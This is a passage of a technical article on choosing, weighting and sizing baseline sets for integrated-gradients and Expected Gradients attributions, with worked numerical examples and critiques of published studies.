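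A centre can also blend groups that the user wants to keep apart. Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, used a single median of normal samples from 19 tissue types as the baseline for tumours. They therefore compared a liver tumour with a mixture of liver, lung, brain and other tissues, so some of its attributions may reflect how liver differs from other tissues. This was reasonable for finding what tumours have in common, since they selected genes with high attributions across many types of cancer. But a doctor who wants to know how one patient's liver tumour differs from healthy liver would need a baseline from healthy livers.

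### When clustering misses a mode

The advantage over random sampling depends on whether the clustering finds the modes. DBSCAN can fail to find them when one mode is much sparser than another, because it uses the same radius everywhere. The eco mode in Sipple's office buildings may be much sparser, because its temperature limits are looser.

Suppose 9,500 confident readings fill a cube with sides of 1 unit, and another 500 fill a separate cube with sides of 3 units. Within a radius of 0.2, a reading inside the first cube has about 318 neighbours, while one in the second has fewer than one on average. If the minimum is five neighbours, DBSCAN labels nearly all of the second cube as noise. The algorithm draws baselines only from clusters, so the second cube contributes few or none. A random sample of 20 readings would include at least one from the second cube 64 per cent of the time. Raising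 the radius to 0.5 solves the problem by giving readings in the second cube about ten neighbours, as long as the two cubes are more than 0.5 apart.

A radius that is too large merges separate modes into one cluster, and a chain of readings between them can do the same. The algorithm then draws only n readings from the combined cluster, which amounts to taking a small random sample. If n is 10 and the rarer mode holds 5 per cent of the cluster, the draws miss it about 60 per cent of the time. A radius that is too small usually does less harm if it only splits a mode into several clusters, because the set is then just larger than necessary.

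The modes are harder to separate when there are many features. Suppose two modes differ by four standard deviations in one feature, and all the other features vary independently by the same amount in both. With three features in total, two readings from the same mode are typically 2.4 standard deviations apart, and two from different modes are 4.7 apart. With 100 features, the figures are 14.1 and 14.7, and individual distances vary by about 1 in either direction, so random variation in the other 99 features hides the difference between the modes.

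Modes that differ in many features remain easy to find. In Sipple's artificial data, the two modes differed in all 16 features, and readings from different modes were typically about five times as far apart as readings from the same mode. Success on such data would be weak evidence that clustering can find modes that differ in only one or two measurements. The ventilation comparison is also an easy case because it used only three measurements.

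One could compress the readings into fewer numbers before clustering them, as Mishra and colleagues do before searching for similar readings. The clusters would then depend partly on the compression method. Jha and colleagues compressed their splicing data with several networks and compared the distances between data points. The rank correlations between networks ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, so mostly the same points were close together whichever network they used.

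Clustering is also sensitive to how the user scales the features. Suppose room temperatures run from 15°C to 25°C, and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1. A night mode at 17°C and a day mode at 22°C are then 0.5 apart. If a faulty sensor reports 200°C even once, the range grows to 185 degrees and the gap shrinks to about 0.03, so clustering may merge the two modes. The confidence threshold should remove the faulty reading, but only after the software has rescaled the data. Recalculating the scale from only the confident readings avoids this.

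Plain Euclidean distance also treats 11 p.m. and midnight as almost a full day apart, because their hour values are 23 and 0. This may split a night mode into two clusters, which does little harm to coverage. But the inflated distance can stop an anomaly at 11 p.m. from matching a very similar normal reading an hour later.

The user can catch some of these failures by measuring the distance from each confident reading, including those that DBSCAN labelled as noise, to its nearest baseline and listing the readings that are farther away than δ. Scattered readings on this list are probably harmless, but a group that shares a time of day or a thermostat setting may be a missing mode, and the user can add some of its members to the baseline set. This check cannot help if poor scaling or irrelevant features have made the distances misleading. Some devices record their operating mode, in which case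 the user can draw n confident readings from each recorded mode instead of clustering.

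## Should attributions from several baselines be averaged, weighted or kept apart?

The user can compute attributions against every baseline in a set and combine the results, instead of comparing each input with only the nearest baseline. Expected Gradients takes a plain average, and later methods weight some baselines more than others.

### What an average explains

Averaged attributions add up to f(x) minus the average baseline score, so they explain why the input's score differs from that average rather than from the score of one particular baseline.

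Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss a bank that forecasts its credit losses in February and again in May. Its risk managers want to know which changed inputs account for the gap between the two forecasts. Integrated gradients with the February inputs as the baseline divides exactly that gap among the inputs. Averaging over a range of plausible earlier inputs instead divides the gap between the May forecast and an average forecast that the bank never made.

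Averaging the attributions can also give a different result from averaging the baselines first. Take the product f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) again. The baseline (0, 3) gives attributions of 6 and 0, and (2, 0) gives 0 and 6, so the averages are 3 and 3. The midpoint of the two baselines, (1, 1.5), gives attributions of 2.25 and 2.25. They sum to less because f is 1.5 at the midpoint but 0 at both baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* notes that the two procedures agree for linear models, and argues for averaging the attributions otherwise.

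Averaging attributions over several baselines misses less than using a single baseline, because a feature that matches some baselines can get credit from the others. But features with common values still get little credit. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a toy model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter, and explains the model's score of 1 for an applicant who is both.

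| Baseline applicants | Share | Attribution to being male | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not good lifters | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Men who are not good lifters | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Men who are good lifters | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model treats the two requirements identically, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit because 90 per cent of the applicants are men. This fairly describes what sets this applicant apart from the others, but it would badly mislead someone checking the model for sex discrimination. Merrick and Taly calculated Shapley values, but integrated gradients gives the same figures if the model multiplies two binary (0 or 1) features.

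Weighting all four combinations of the two features equally would restore the symmetry, giving each feature an attribution of 0.375. But on real data, uniform weighting includes baselines that hardly ever occur. Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, and explained its low score for a person with no capital gains. Over 90 per cent of the people in the data have none. Nearly every uniformly drawn baseline had some capital gains, so the feature's attribution was −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the baselines came from the data.

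Averaging adds little if the baselines all lie on the same path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines from the straight line between an initial baseline and the explained input, and proves that their average attribution equals a single weighted path integral. Each gradient's weight is proportional to the share of baselines that lie before it on the path, so gradients near the explained input count most. This can bring back saturation. In the earlier one-feature example, where the score rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and then stays flat, drawing baselines evenly along the path cuts the attribution from 1 to 0.25. Half of those baselines already have the full score, so their attributions are 0.

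### Evidence for Expected Gradients

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with integrated gradients on artificial data with 60 features, some in groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated. They used 18 measures of how the model's output changes when features are kept or removed in order of attribution. Expected Gradients did better on 17 of the 18, mostly by about 2 per cent and by at most 7 per cent. On a second dataset, with independent features, it did as well or better on all 18.

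The researchers report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the first result. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin, so it treats the measures as independent. But the measures are closely related and all test the same model on the same data, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. Averaging could also make little difference on this data, because the correct answer was a linear function of the features. For a linear model, averaging attributions over many baselines gives the same result as using the mean of those baselines.

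A later test on a real problem suggests that averaging improves consistency more than accuracy. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, studied a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. They measured how much the ranks of the top 100 variants changed when they switched the baseline from one healthy person to another.

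| Measure | Integrated gradients | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of ranks across baselines (lower is better) | 68,400 | 21,300 |
| Agreement between networks trained from different random seeds (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The variances correspond to a typical movement of about 260 places in a list of 1,654 with integrated gradients, and about 150 with Expected Gradients. That is a large improvement, although 150 places is still a lot. The gains on the deletion and insertion tests were small and not statistically significant.

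Niwarthana and colleagues also proposed a method that replaces the straight line with a route through the genotypes of real people and averages over several such routes. Using only one route raised its deletion score from 0.35 to 0.37, on a version of the test that favours their method. Dropping the requirement to pass through real genotypes raised it to 0.42. For this model, passing through real genotypes seems to matter more than averaging over several routes.

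Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, chose baselines to fit their question. They trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark. Most collisions come from known processes, called the background, and the researchers wanted to know how the rare events differ from it. A baseline of zeros is unsuitable for this because some features can never be 0, and an angle of 0 is a specific direction. A single background event is also risky, because if its total momentum happens to be unusually high, that feature will get little credit. They therefore averaged over about 200 background events, 20 from each of ten processes.

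To test the result, the researchers retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features. Features chosen with averaged baselines gave better accuracy than those chosen with zeros when the list had fewer than about 15 features, but there was little difference for longer lists. This supports using background events as baselines, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the researchers did not test a single background event.

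### Effects that cancel out

Merrick and Taly show that averaging attributions can hide a feature's importance. They use a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals and explain its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. When this prediction is compared with the whole dataset, the hour gets an average attribution of only 3, because its attribution is strongly positive against some baselines and strongly negative against others. The average makes the hour look unimportant, although it has the largest attribution of any feature in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

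To separate these effects, they calculate the attributions against each baseline and then apply k-means clustering to the attributions.

| Baselines | Share of data | Average prediction | Attribution to hour | Attribution to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 151 | 3 | 47 |
| Cluster 1 | 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| Cluster 2 | 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| Cluster 3 | 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
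| Cluster 4 | 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| Cluster 5 | 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |

Cluster 2 probably consists mainly of night-time hours, when few people rent bicycles, so 9 p.m. is busy by comparison. Cluster 3 probably contains the rush hours, which are busier than 9 p.m. Both comparisons are true and useful, but the average of 3 doesn't show either of them.

Many uninformative baselines can also dilute an effect without any change of sign. In the income model, 55 per cent of the baselines were people much like the one in question, so there was almost nothing to explain and every attribution was close to zero. Another 4 per cent had very high predicted incomes, and capital gains had an attribution of −0.70 against them. Averaging over the whole dataset reduced this to the −0.03 mentioned earlier.

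Sipple and Youssef group similar readings before computing any attributions, whereas Merrick and Taly cluster baselines by the attributions they produce, so two very different baselines can share a cluster if they lead to the same explanation. The resulting summary is compact, but the user still has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common. The method also saves no computation, since every baseline needs its own attributions first. Merrick and Taly chose five clusters arbitrarily, and they note that more clusters make the summary more precise but longer. At the least, they recommend checking how widely the attributions vary before relying on the average.

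*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) proposes the median as an alternative to the mean for summarising attributions over a set of reference points. Taking the median of each feature's attributions would limit the influence of extreme baselines, but the medians need not add up to any difference in score. Nor would the median help much in the bicycle example, because the attributions for the hour are spread widely around a centre close to zero.

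For fault diagnosis, it is usually better to keep the explanations separate. In Sipple and Youssef's example of an anomaly equally far from two modes, averaging the attributions would give [0.5, 0.5]. This assigns equal responsibility to both measurements, although changing either one alone would make the reading normal. A technician would learn more from seeing both explanations, each with its own expected values.

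### Comparing an input with its own group

If only one comparison group is relevant, the user can restrict the baselines to that group before averaging. Merrick and Taly give the example of a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the baselines are all applications, whose average risk is 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio have attributions of almost zero. With only accepted applications as baselines, whose average risk is 0.05, the attributions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, which together account for nearly a third of the gap between 0.05 and 0.28. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise argues that a user cannot interpret such attributions without knowing which background data they refer to.

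*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses clustering to choose the group each person is compared with. In one example, it explains a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man will die within fifteen years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. An epidemiologist would rarely make that comparison, so the researchers used k-means to divide the data into eight clusters by age and sex alone, and compared each person only with the cluster whose centre was nearest. When the man was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more, because being active is less common at that age.

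The paper recommends clustering on meaningful features that people cannot change, which concentrates the attributions on features a patient might be able to change. In a deletion test, attributions for older men did substantially better with baselines from their own cluster than with baselines from the general population. However, the test replaced deleted features with the average for older men, which favours baselines from that group.

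Restricting the group also removes the grouping features from the explanation, whether or not the model relies on them. In the hiring example, comparing a man only with other men gives his sex an attribution of zero, so a model that hired on sex alone would appear not to use it. This approach suits questions about an individual within a group but is poor for auditing how a model treats the groups.

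### Weighted Integrated Gradients

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that Expected Gradients counts good and bad baselines equally. Their method scores each baseline separately for every explained input:

1. Compute integrated gradients with that baseline and rank the features by attribution.
2. Mask the features in that order and find the smallest number, D, that halves the model's score.
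3. Give the baseline a weight proportional to 1/D, and scale the weights to add up to 1.

If three baselines need D = 100, 200 and 400 masked pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A binary search finds D with few runs of the model, provided the score falls steadily as more pixels are masked. The published pseudocode moves the search in the wrong direction, so an implementation needs to reverse the two updates. An optional filter discards the baselines with the largest D.

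Tran and colleagues tested the method on six image classifiers, where it lowered the area under the deletion curve by 24 to 35 per cent compared with Expected Gradients. On ResNet50, for instance, the area fell from 0.045 to 0.029. But D is the point on the deletion curve where the score has fallen by half, so the method favours baselines that do well on nearly the same test the researchers used to judge it.

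Their second measure is more independent. It counts how many of the highest-ranked pixels fall inside the object's outline, and these scores rose by 7 to 17 per cent. This is better evidence of a real gain, although the background may also be relevant to a network's prediction. Both methods used only 5 to 10 baselines per image, whereas Erion and colleagues used 200 in their benchmark. Part of the gain may therefore come from reducing the influence of a few unlucky draws, which would matter less in a larger sample.

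The benefit of discarding baselines is unclear. In the table of results for ResNet50, filtering lowers the deletion score only from 0.02879 to 0.02870, but the text accompanying a plot for the same network says that removing the three worst baselines lowers it to 0.0140. The paper also says that filtering cuts computation by 40 to 50 per cent, but the method has to compute a baseline's attributions before it can score the baseline, and that step takes most of the computation. The paper's proof of lower variance is of limited use because it assumes that the weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each baseline's attributions, which scoring by D does not guarantee.

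Weights that depend on the input x cause a deeper problem. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline scores, so the score that x is compared with changes with x. Suppose two baselines score 0.1 and 0.5, and two photographs both score 0.9. If the first photograph's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, its attributions add up to 0.72. If the second's are 0.2 and 0.8, they add up to 0.48, even though the model gave both photographs the same score. Comparing the two sets of attributions, or averaging them to find which features matter overall, would mix attributions measured from a reference score of 0.18 with attributions measured from 0.42.

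Choosing the nearest normal reading also makes the baseline depend on the input, but a technician can understand the rule without knowing anything about the model, because it compares the device with the most similar normal state on record. Every baseline in the set scores between 1 − ε and 1, so the total to explain barely depends on which one the rule selects. Weighting by D can't be described so plainly. It favours whichever comparison gives the most effective pixel ranking, which may be what a user wants for locating an object in a photograph, but the user doesn't learn what the object is being compared with.

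### Weights for a clustered set

Averaging over a clustered baseline set needs care because clustering deliberately over-represents rare modes. Suppose one mode holds 95 per cent of the confident readings and another holds 5 per cent, and a feature has an attribution of 1 against baselines in the common mode and 5 against those in the rare one. Its average over the data is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, but a plain average over ten baselines from each cluster is 3.

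The remedy is to average the attributions within each cluster, then weight each cluster by its share of the data. With ten baselines per cluster, each one from the common mode gets a weight of 0.095 and each one from the rare mode gets 0.005. The result is again 1.2, and the rare mode is certain to be included. The figure of 3 would apply if a device were equally likely to be in either mode.

Weighting k-means centres by cluster size does not fully correct them, because the readings in a cluster may have quite different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) similarly notes that a random sample of background rows approximates the Shapley values for the training data, while k-means centres define a compressed background with its own Shapley values. A disagreement between the two is therefore not only sampling error, and may remain even with better estimates of each.

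Bardhan and colleagues averaged attributions over their ten background processes in two ways, weighting the processes equally and weighting each by how often it occurs in the collider. With equal weights, the masses of certain particle jets ranked among the top five features, even though these masses do little to separate the rare events from the background. Weighting by frequency moved them much lower, but the retrained networks performed only slightly better. The frequency weights also made the average depend heavily on the few events drawn from the most common processes, because some processes are far more common than others but each supplied about 20 events.

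## How many baselines are enough?

The number of baselines needed depends heavily on how the software uses them. If it compares each explained input only with its nearest baseline, the set must cover the confident region so that every kind of normal reading has a baseline nearby. If it averages attributions over the whole set, the set must reproduce an average over some distribution, usually the training data.

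The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. With 100 baselines and 200 steps per path, a nearest-baseline explanation takes 100 distance calculations and 200 gradient evaluations. An average over all 100 baselines takes 20,000 gradient evaluations if the software integrates along every path in full. Doubling the number of baselines adds 100 distance calculations to the nearest-baseline explanation and 20,000 gradient evaluations to the average.

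### How close together baselines need to be

Sipple and Youssef argue that a sparse sample of confident readings can represent the normal modes, because nearby baselines lead to nearly the same explanation. Their theorem covers two baselines that are equally far from an anomaly and have the same score. As the distance between the baselines shrinks to zero, so does the difference between their attributions for each feature.

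This is a statement about a limit. It gives no figure for baselines that are, say, 0.1 apart, so we can't use it to decide how sparse the sample may be. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the straight path from a to c₁ as if it ran from a to c₂ and then on to c₁. This doesn't affect the total change in score, which depends only on the two ends of the path, but it can affect a single feature's share, which depends on the route.

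The proof assumes only that the gradients are bounded, which is not enough. Take F = max(x₁, x₂), with the anomaly at (0, 0) and baselines at (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The baselines are close together and equally far from the anomaly, and F is 1 at both. But x₁ gets all the attribution with the first baseline and x₂ gets all of it with the second, because that input is larger along the path. The attributions stay the same if the baselines move even closer together, to (1, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1), although no gradient exceeds 1.

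The attributions do not converge here because the gradient jumps where x₁ = x₂ and the two paths run along opposite sides of the jump. Networks built from ReLU units contain many such jumps, but most paths cross them rather than run alongside them, and the attributions then converge. If the gradient is continuous, the theorem's conclusion holds even if the baselines have unequal distances and scores.

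A slightly stronger assumption gives a usable figure. Write g for the gradient of F with respect to feature d. Suppose that g never exceeds M in size, and that it changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. The attribution of feature d with baseline c is

IG_d(a, c) = (c − a)_d · ∫₀¹ g(a + α(c − a)) dα

Subtracting the attribution for c₂ from the one for c₁ leaves two terms:

(c₁ − c₂)_d · ∫₀¹ g(a + α(c₁ − a)) dα + (c₂ − a)_d · ∫₀¹ [g(a + α(c₁ − a)) − g(a + α(c₂ − a))] dα

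The first integral is an average of gradients, so it is at most M. In the second, the two paths are α‖c₁ − c₂‖ apart at position α, so the gradients there differ by at most L·α·‖c₁ − c₂‖. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½. The attribution of feature d therefore changes by at most

M·|c₁ − c₂|_d + |c₂ − a|_d · L·‖c₁ − c₂‖ / 2

The bound covers the worst case, so actual changes are often much smaller. In the product example, f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) cut the attribution to x₁ from 3 to 1.5. With M = 3 and L = 1, the bound on this change is 4.

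Suppose a detector's features all run from 0 to 1, M is 2 and L is 6. These values suit a score that climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 along a logistic curve over about half of a feature's range. If the anomaly differs from its baseline by 0.5 in feature d, the bound is at most 3.5 times the distance between the two baselines. The change in attribution then stays below about 0.1 if the baselines are within 0.029 of each other, and below about 0.25 if they are within 0.071.

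The right tolerance depends on the technician. Sipple and Youssef call two baselines equivalent if their attributions lead an expert to the same diagnosis. A change of 0.25 would probably not alter the diagnosis when one measurement has an attribution of 0.8 and the rest have almost none, but a much smaller change could reverse the order of two measurements with attributions of 0.5 and 0.4.

### From cluster radius to number of baselines

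These distances determine how many baselines a cluster needs. If no two readings in a cluster are more than 0.029 apart, a single draw can represent all of them at a tolerance of 0.1. A wider cluster needs several draws, so that every reading lies within some distance δ of a baseline.

Suppose the cluster is a k-dimensional ball of radius R. A ball of radius δ fills (δ/R)ᵏ of its volume, so covering the cluster takes at least (R/δ)ᵏ baselines. The table gives this minimum for a cluster of radius 0.14, using the detector above.

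| Independent directions (k) | Change of up to 0.25 (δ = 0.071) | Change of up to 0.1 (δ = 0.029) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 7 | 128 | 78,125 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 244 million |

A sparse sample can be enough for three measurements, as in Sipple and Youssef's scatter plots of clustered baselines. With seven, the stricter tolerance already requires more baselines than the 60,425 readings in Sipple's building data. Halving δ multiplies the minimum number of baselines by 8 in three dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

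Real data usually needs fewer baselines than its number of columns suggests. If twelve measurements on a ventilation device mostly follow the weather, the time of day and the thermostat setting, k is closer to 3 than to 12. The user may also accept covering 95 per cent of readings rather than all of them.

The table is too optimistic in another respect. Covering the cluster ensures that some baseline lies within δ of the normal reading closest to the anomaly, but the software may pick a different baseline. The readings on the side of the cluster facing the anomaly are all almost equally far from it, so a small gap in coverage can change which baseline is nearest. For an anomaly 0.5 from a rounded cluster, with δ = 0.029, the chosen baseline can be up to 0.17 from the closest reading. If another mode is almost as close, the software can pick a baseline from that mode instead.

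A guarantee is therefore unattainable for most detectors with many features, and few users know M and L anyway. It makes more sense to test the set directly by drawing two baseline sets of the same size, explaining the same past anomalies with both, and checking how often the leading measurements differ. If they differ too often, the user can enlarge the set with little extra computation, since this adds only distance calculations. The user can even keep every confident reading, although the nearest one then tends to come from the extreme edge of a mode.

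The baseline set must first include every mode. With random sampling, this takes about three divided by the smallest mode's share draws, based on the earlier calculation of missed modes.

### The error of an average

If a feature's attributions vary between baselines with a standard deviation of s, the average over n random baselines typically differs from the true average by s/√n. This formula does not include the number of features, so averaging can work with a few hundred baselines even in 784 dimensions, where covering the space would be infeasible.

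However, the error falls slowly, since halving it takes four times as many baselines. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that a random sample needs 100 points for a relative error of 10 per cent and 10,000 for 1 per cent.

That rule assumes that s is about as large as the average, but s can be much larger when positive and negative attributions cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the hour's average attribution was only 3 rentals, while the differences between the five clusters alone imply a standard deviation of about 117. With 100 random baselines, the typical error would be about 12 rentals, four times the average itself.

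Expected Gradients averages over baselines with less computation because each draw needs only one gradient evaluation. Single draws are noisier than fully integrated paths because they vary with the point on the path as well as the baseline, but they usually make better use of computing time.

Suppose that a feature's contribution along a path and its attribution across baselines both have a standard deviation of s. Integrating 100 baselines with 200 gradients each then gives an error of s/10 and takes 20,000 gradients. A single draw of a random baseline and a random point on its path has a variance of 2s², so 200 draws also give an error of s/10, with a hundredth of the gradients. The advantage shrinks if the gradients have sharp spikes along the path. If the variance along the path were 100 times the variance between baselines, the same precision would take 10,100 draws.

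Full integration allows a completeness check for each baseline. A single draw uses only one point on the path, so its contributions may not add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

Erion and colleagues measured how quickly Expected Gradients converges before running their 60-feature benchmark. They explained all 1,000 examples with 1,000 background samples each and used the result as a reference. They repeated the calculation with fewer samples and plotted the mean absolute difference from the reference. They judged the attributions well converged by 100 to 200 samples, and used 200.

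The curve flattens there because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but some error remains. In units of the standard deviation of a single draw, the expected error is 0.10 at 100 samples, 0.07 at 200 and 0.03 at 1,000. The plot also averages over 1,000 examples and 60 features, so it doesn't show the worst cases. A network with sharper gradients than this linear task requires could well need more samples.

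A single baseline draw per example can be enough when training a network. Erion and colleagues penalised undesirable attributions during training, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels, and found that one draw worked because the errors averaged out over many examples. This averaging doesn't reduce the error in a single explanation that someone reads on its own.

### Choosing the number by precision

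Since the error depends on s, the user can estimate s from a small pilot sample and work out how many baselines a given precision needs. For a 95 per cent margin of error of ±h,

n = (1.96 · s / h)²

If attributions vary between baselines with a standard deviation of 0.2, a margin of ±0.05 needs 62 baselines and a margin of ±0.02 needs 385. For the hour in the bicycle example, a margin of ±5 rentals needs about 2,100 baselines. With single draws, s is the standard deviation across the draws. Software can update s after each draw and use it to decide when to stop.

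A pilot sample can badly underestimate s if it misses a rare mode. Suppose a feature has an attribution of 10 against baselines in a mode with 1 per cent of the data, and 0 against all others. A pilot of 50 baselines misses that mode 61 per cent of the time. The estimate of s is then zero, which suggests that one baseline is enough. Drawing from every known mode and weighting each by its share of the data avoids this.

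Common set sizes seem to be based more on computing time than on any such calculation. In one example that Baniecki and colleagues collected, some explainers in the standard SHAP software draw 100 rows at random from any larger background dataset. Another project used 512 background samples for most of its tabular datasets but 128 for images of digits.

Some researchers try several background sizes and check whether the results change. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement-like material made from slag, compared SHAP backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. The attribution magnitudes and feature rankings were very similar at all four sizes. This supports using a small background to estimate overall feature importance, which was the study's purpose. It is weaker evidence about individual explanations, because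 averaging over many inputs cancels some of the error. Going from 50 rows to 200 also only halves the error.

It also matters what a study counts as a "sample". *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that GradientSHAP, a common software name for Expected Gradients, settles after a few samples, while a general-purpose SHAP estimator needs about 100. But the test used 72 pairs, each with one baseline and one explained input, and GradientSHAP's samples were points on the path between them. The result shows that the path was easy to integrate, not how many baselines an average needs.

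### Rankings can need more baselines than values

Most people read attributions as a ranked list, and a small error can reorder features that are nearly tied. Suppose two features have true average attributions of 0.20 and 0.19, and the difference between them varies across baselines with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 baselines, the estimated difference has a typical error of 0.02, twice the true gap, so the features are ranked in the wrong order about 31 per cent of the time. It takes 1,600 baselines to cut this to about 2 per cent.

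*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives an example of a refused loan. The first run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length highest. A second run, with the same model and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. In the main experiments, which used 100 background rows, the top-ranked features often changed between runs even when the model was confident. The distance usually used to compare two sets of attributions could make such runs look stable.

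Some of this comes from SHAP's random sampling of feature combinations rather than from the background, and the researchers could not fully control that sampling. They cite earlier work in which stability improved as the background grew from 100 rows to 1,000, so more rows seem to help, but they add computing time. Even with 100 rows, explaining the predictions for 9,000 loan applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

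### Kernel thinning

Choosing baselines more carefully can be an alternative to drawing more of them. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of four random values typically differs from the true mean of 0.5 by about 0.14, but the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 average exactly 0.5. Kernel thinning searches for a similarly balanced subset of data with many features.

The algorithm goes through the data in pairs and splits each pair between two halves, keeping the halves as similar as possible. It then keeps one half and repeats the process until the subset is small enough. It measures similarity by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between a function's average over the subset and its average over the full data, across a large family of smooth functions. If attributions vary smoothly with the baseline, a subset with a small discrepancy should give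 nearly the same average attributions as the full data.

Baniecki and colleagues call this approach "compress then explain". They reduced n data points to about √n, which took less than a second for 20,000 points. They measured error against the explanation from the full validation data, or from a much larger part of it when the dataset was very big. For Expected Gradients, compression gave 35 per cent less error than random samples of the same size on handwritten digits, 40 per cent less on pictures of clothing and 21 per cent less on the CIFAR10 photographs.

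In the experiments, random samples had to be two to three times as large as thinned ones to reach the same error. The square-root rule gives similar figures for two of the three datasets, where cutting the error by 35 per cent would take 2.4 times as many random baselines and cutting it by 40 per cent would take 2.8 times as many. The factor is only 1.6 for CIFAR10, so the saving depends on the data. Each baseline in these tests had a path of 50 steps, so using even modestly fewer baselines saves far more computing time than the one second spent on thinning.

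*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that thinning could reduce the differences in attribution values, but that the top-ranked features still changed about as much as with random sampling. This fits the calculation above, since cutting the error from 0.02 to 0.013 still leaves it larger than a gap of 0.01.

### Why clustering did worse at averaging

Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids, which divides the data into clusters and uses the most central real example in each as a baseline. It often gave larger errors. They explain this by showing that, on five datasets, the medoids did not consistently match the distribution of the data better than a random sample did.

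That is not surprising, because k-medoids instead minimises the distance from each data point to its nearest medoid, which is close to what coverage requires. As with any clustered set, a plain average of the medoids gives small, remote groups too much influence unless the user weights them by cluster size.

Central examples also leave out the edges of each cluster, and no weighting can restore them. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 within a cluster, and the attribution equals the square of the feature's value. The true average is 0.33, but the medoid at 0.5 gives 0.25.

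These results are therefore not evidence against Sipple and Youssef's clustered sets, which supply one nearby baseline at a time. Thinning would do this badly. If a mode has 20 of 20,000 readings, its proportional share of a 128-reading subset is about 0.13 readings, so the subset will usually miss the mode, even when the average over the subset is excellent.

### What a language model required

*XU-RS* uses Expected Gradients to explain a language model's uncertainty about its answer to a medical question, with other questions as baselines. For one model, each explanation used 512 draws from 256 reference prompts. For another, the researchers used 1,024 draws from a collection of 1,024 prompts, and the rankings failed their stability checks. The rankings passed when the researchers averaged over three such collections, for a total of 3,072 draws. These checks were somewhat lenient, because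 some compared the full average with averages of two of the same three collections.

Rankings can be stable even when the attribution values are inaccurate. On four artificial questions, the ranking of the words hardly changed when the researchers took more samples, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the attributions missed the total they should have added up to by a median of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the researchers' limit of 0.01. The words' attributions were far enough apart for their order to settle before their values did, unlike in the loan example, where the features were nearly tied.

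For one of these questions, the researchers then integrated the path from each of 128 reference prompts in full. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 143 times as many as each explanation took in the main study of the smaller model. The average gap in the total fell to 0.004. Using the finest spacing on all 128 paths, instead of on only five, would have taken 262,144.

That computation made the average over those 128 prompts more accurate but did not make the prompts more representative of the training data. By the square-root rule, an average over 128 random prompts still has a typical error of about 9 per cent of the standard deviation between prompts. Reducing that to 3 per cent would take more than 1,100 prompts, however finely the software integrated each path.

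## Is a baseline generated for each input better than one taken from the data?

Even a very large baseline set may contain nothing that closely matches the input being explained. Suppose a network detects a tumour in a patient's brain scan. The best baseline would be the same scan without the tumour, but no such scan exists. The hospital's healthy scans come from other people with differently shaped heads, so using one as the baseline would give some of the attribution to differences in anatomy.

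A counterfactual baseline is a version of the explained input, altered so that the model assigns it to another class. Ideally, it differs from the input only in what matters for the prediction. Producing one usually requires a generative network, which learns from data to make realistic new examples.

### The same scan without the disease

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect counterfactual as a healthy version of a scan that differs only in the diseased pixels. When this counterfactual is the baseline, all other pixels get zero attribution because they match it, and the diseased pixels share the whole difference in score.

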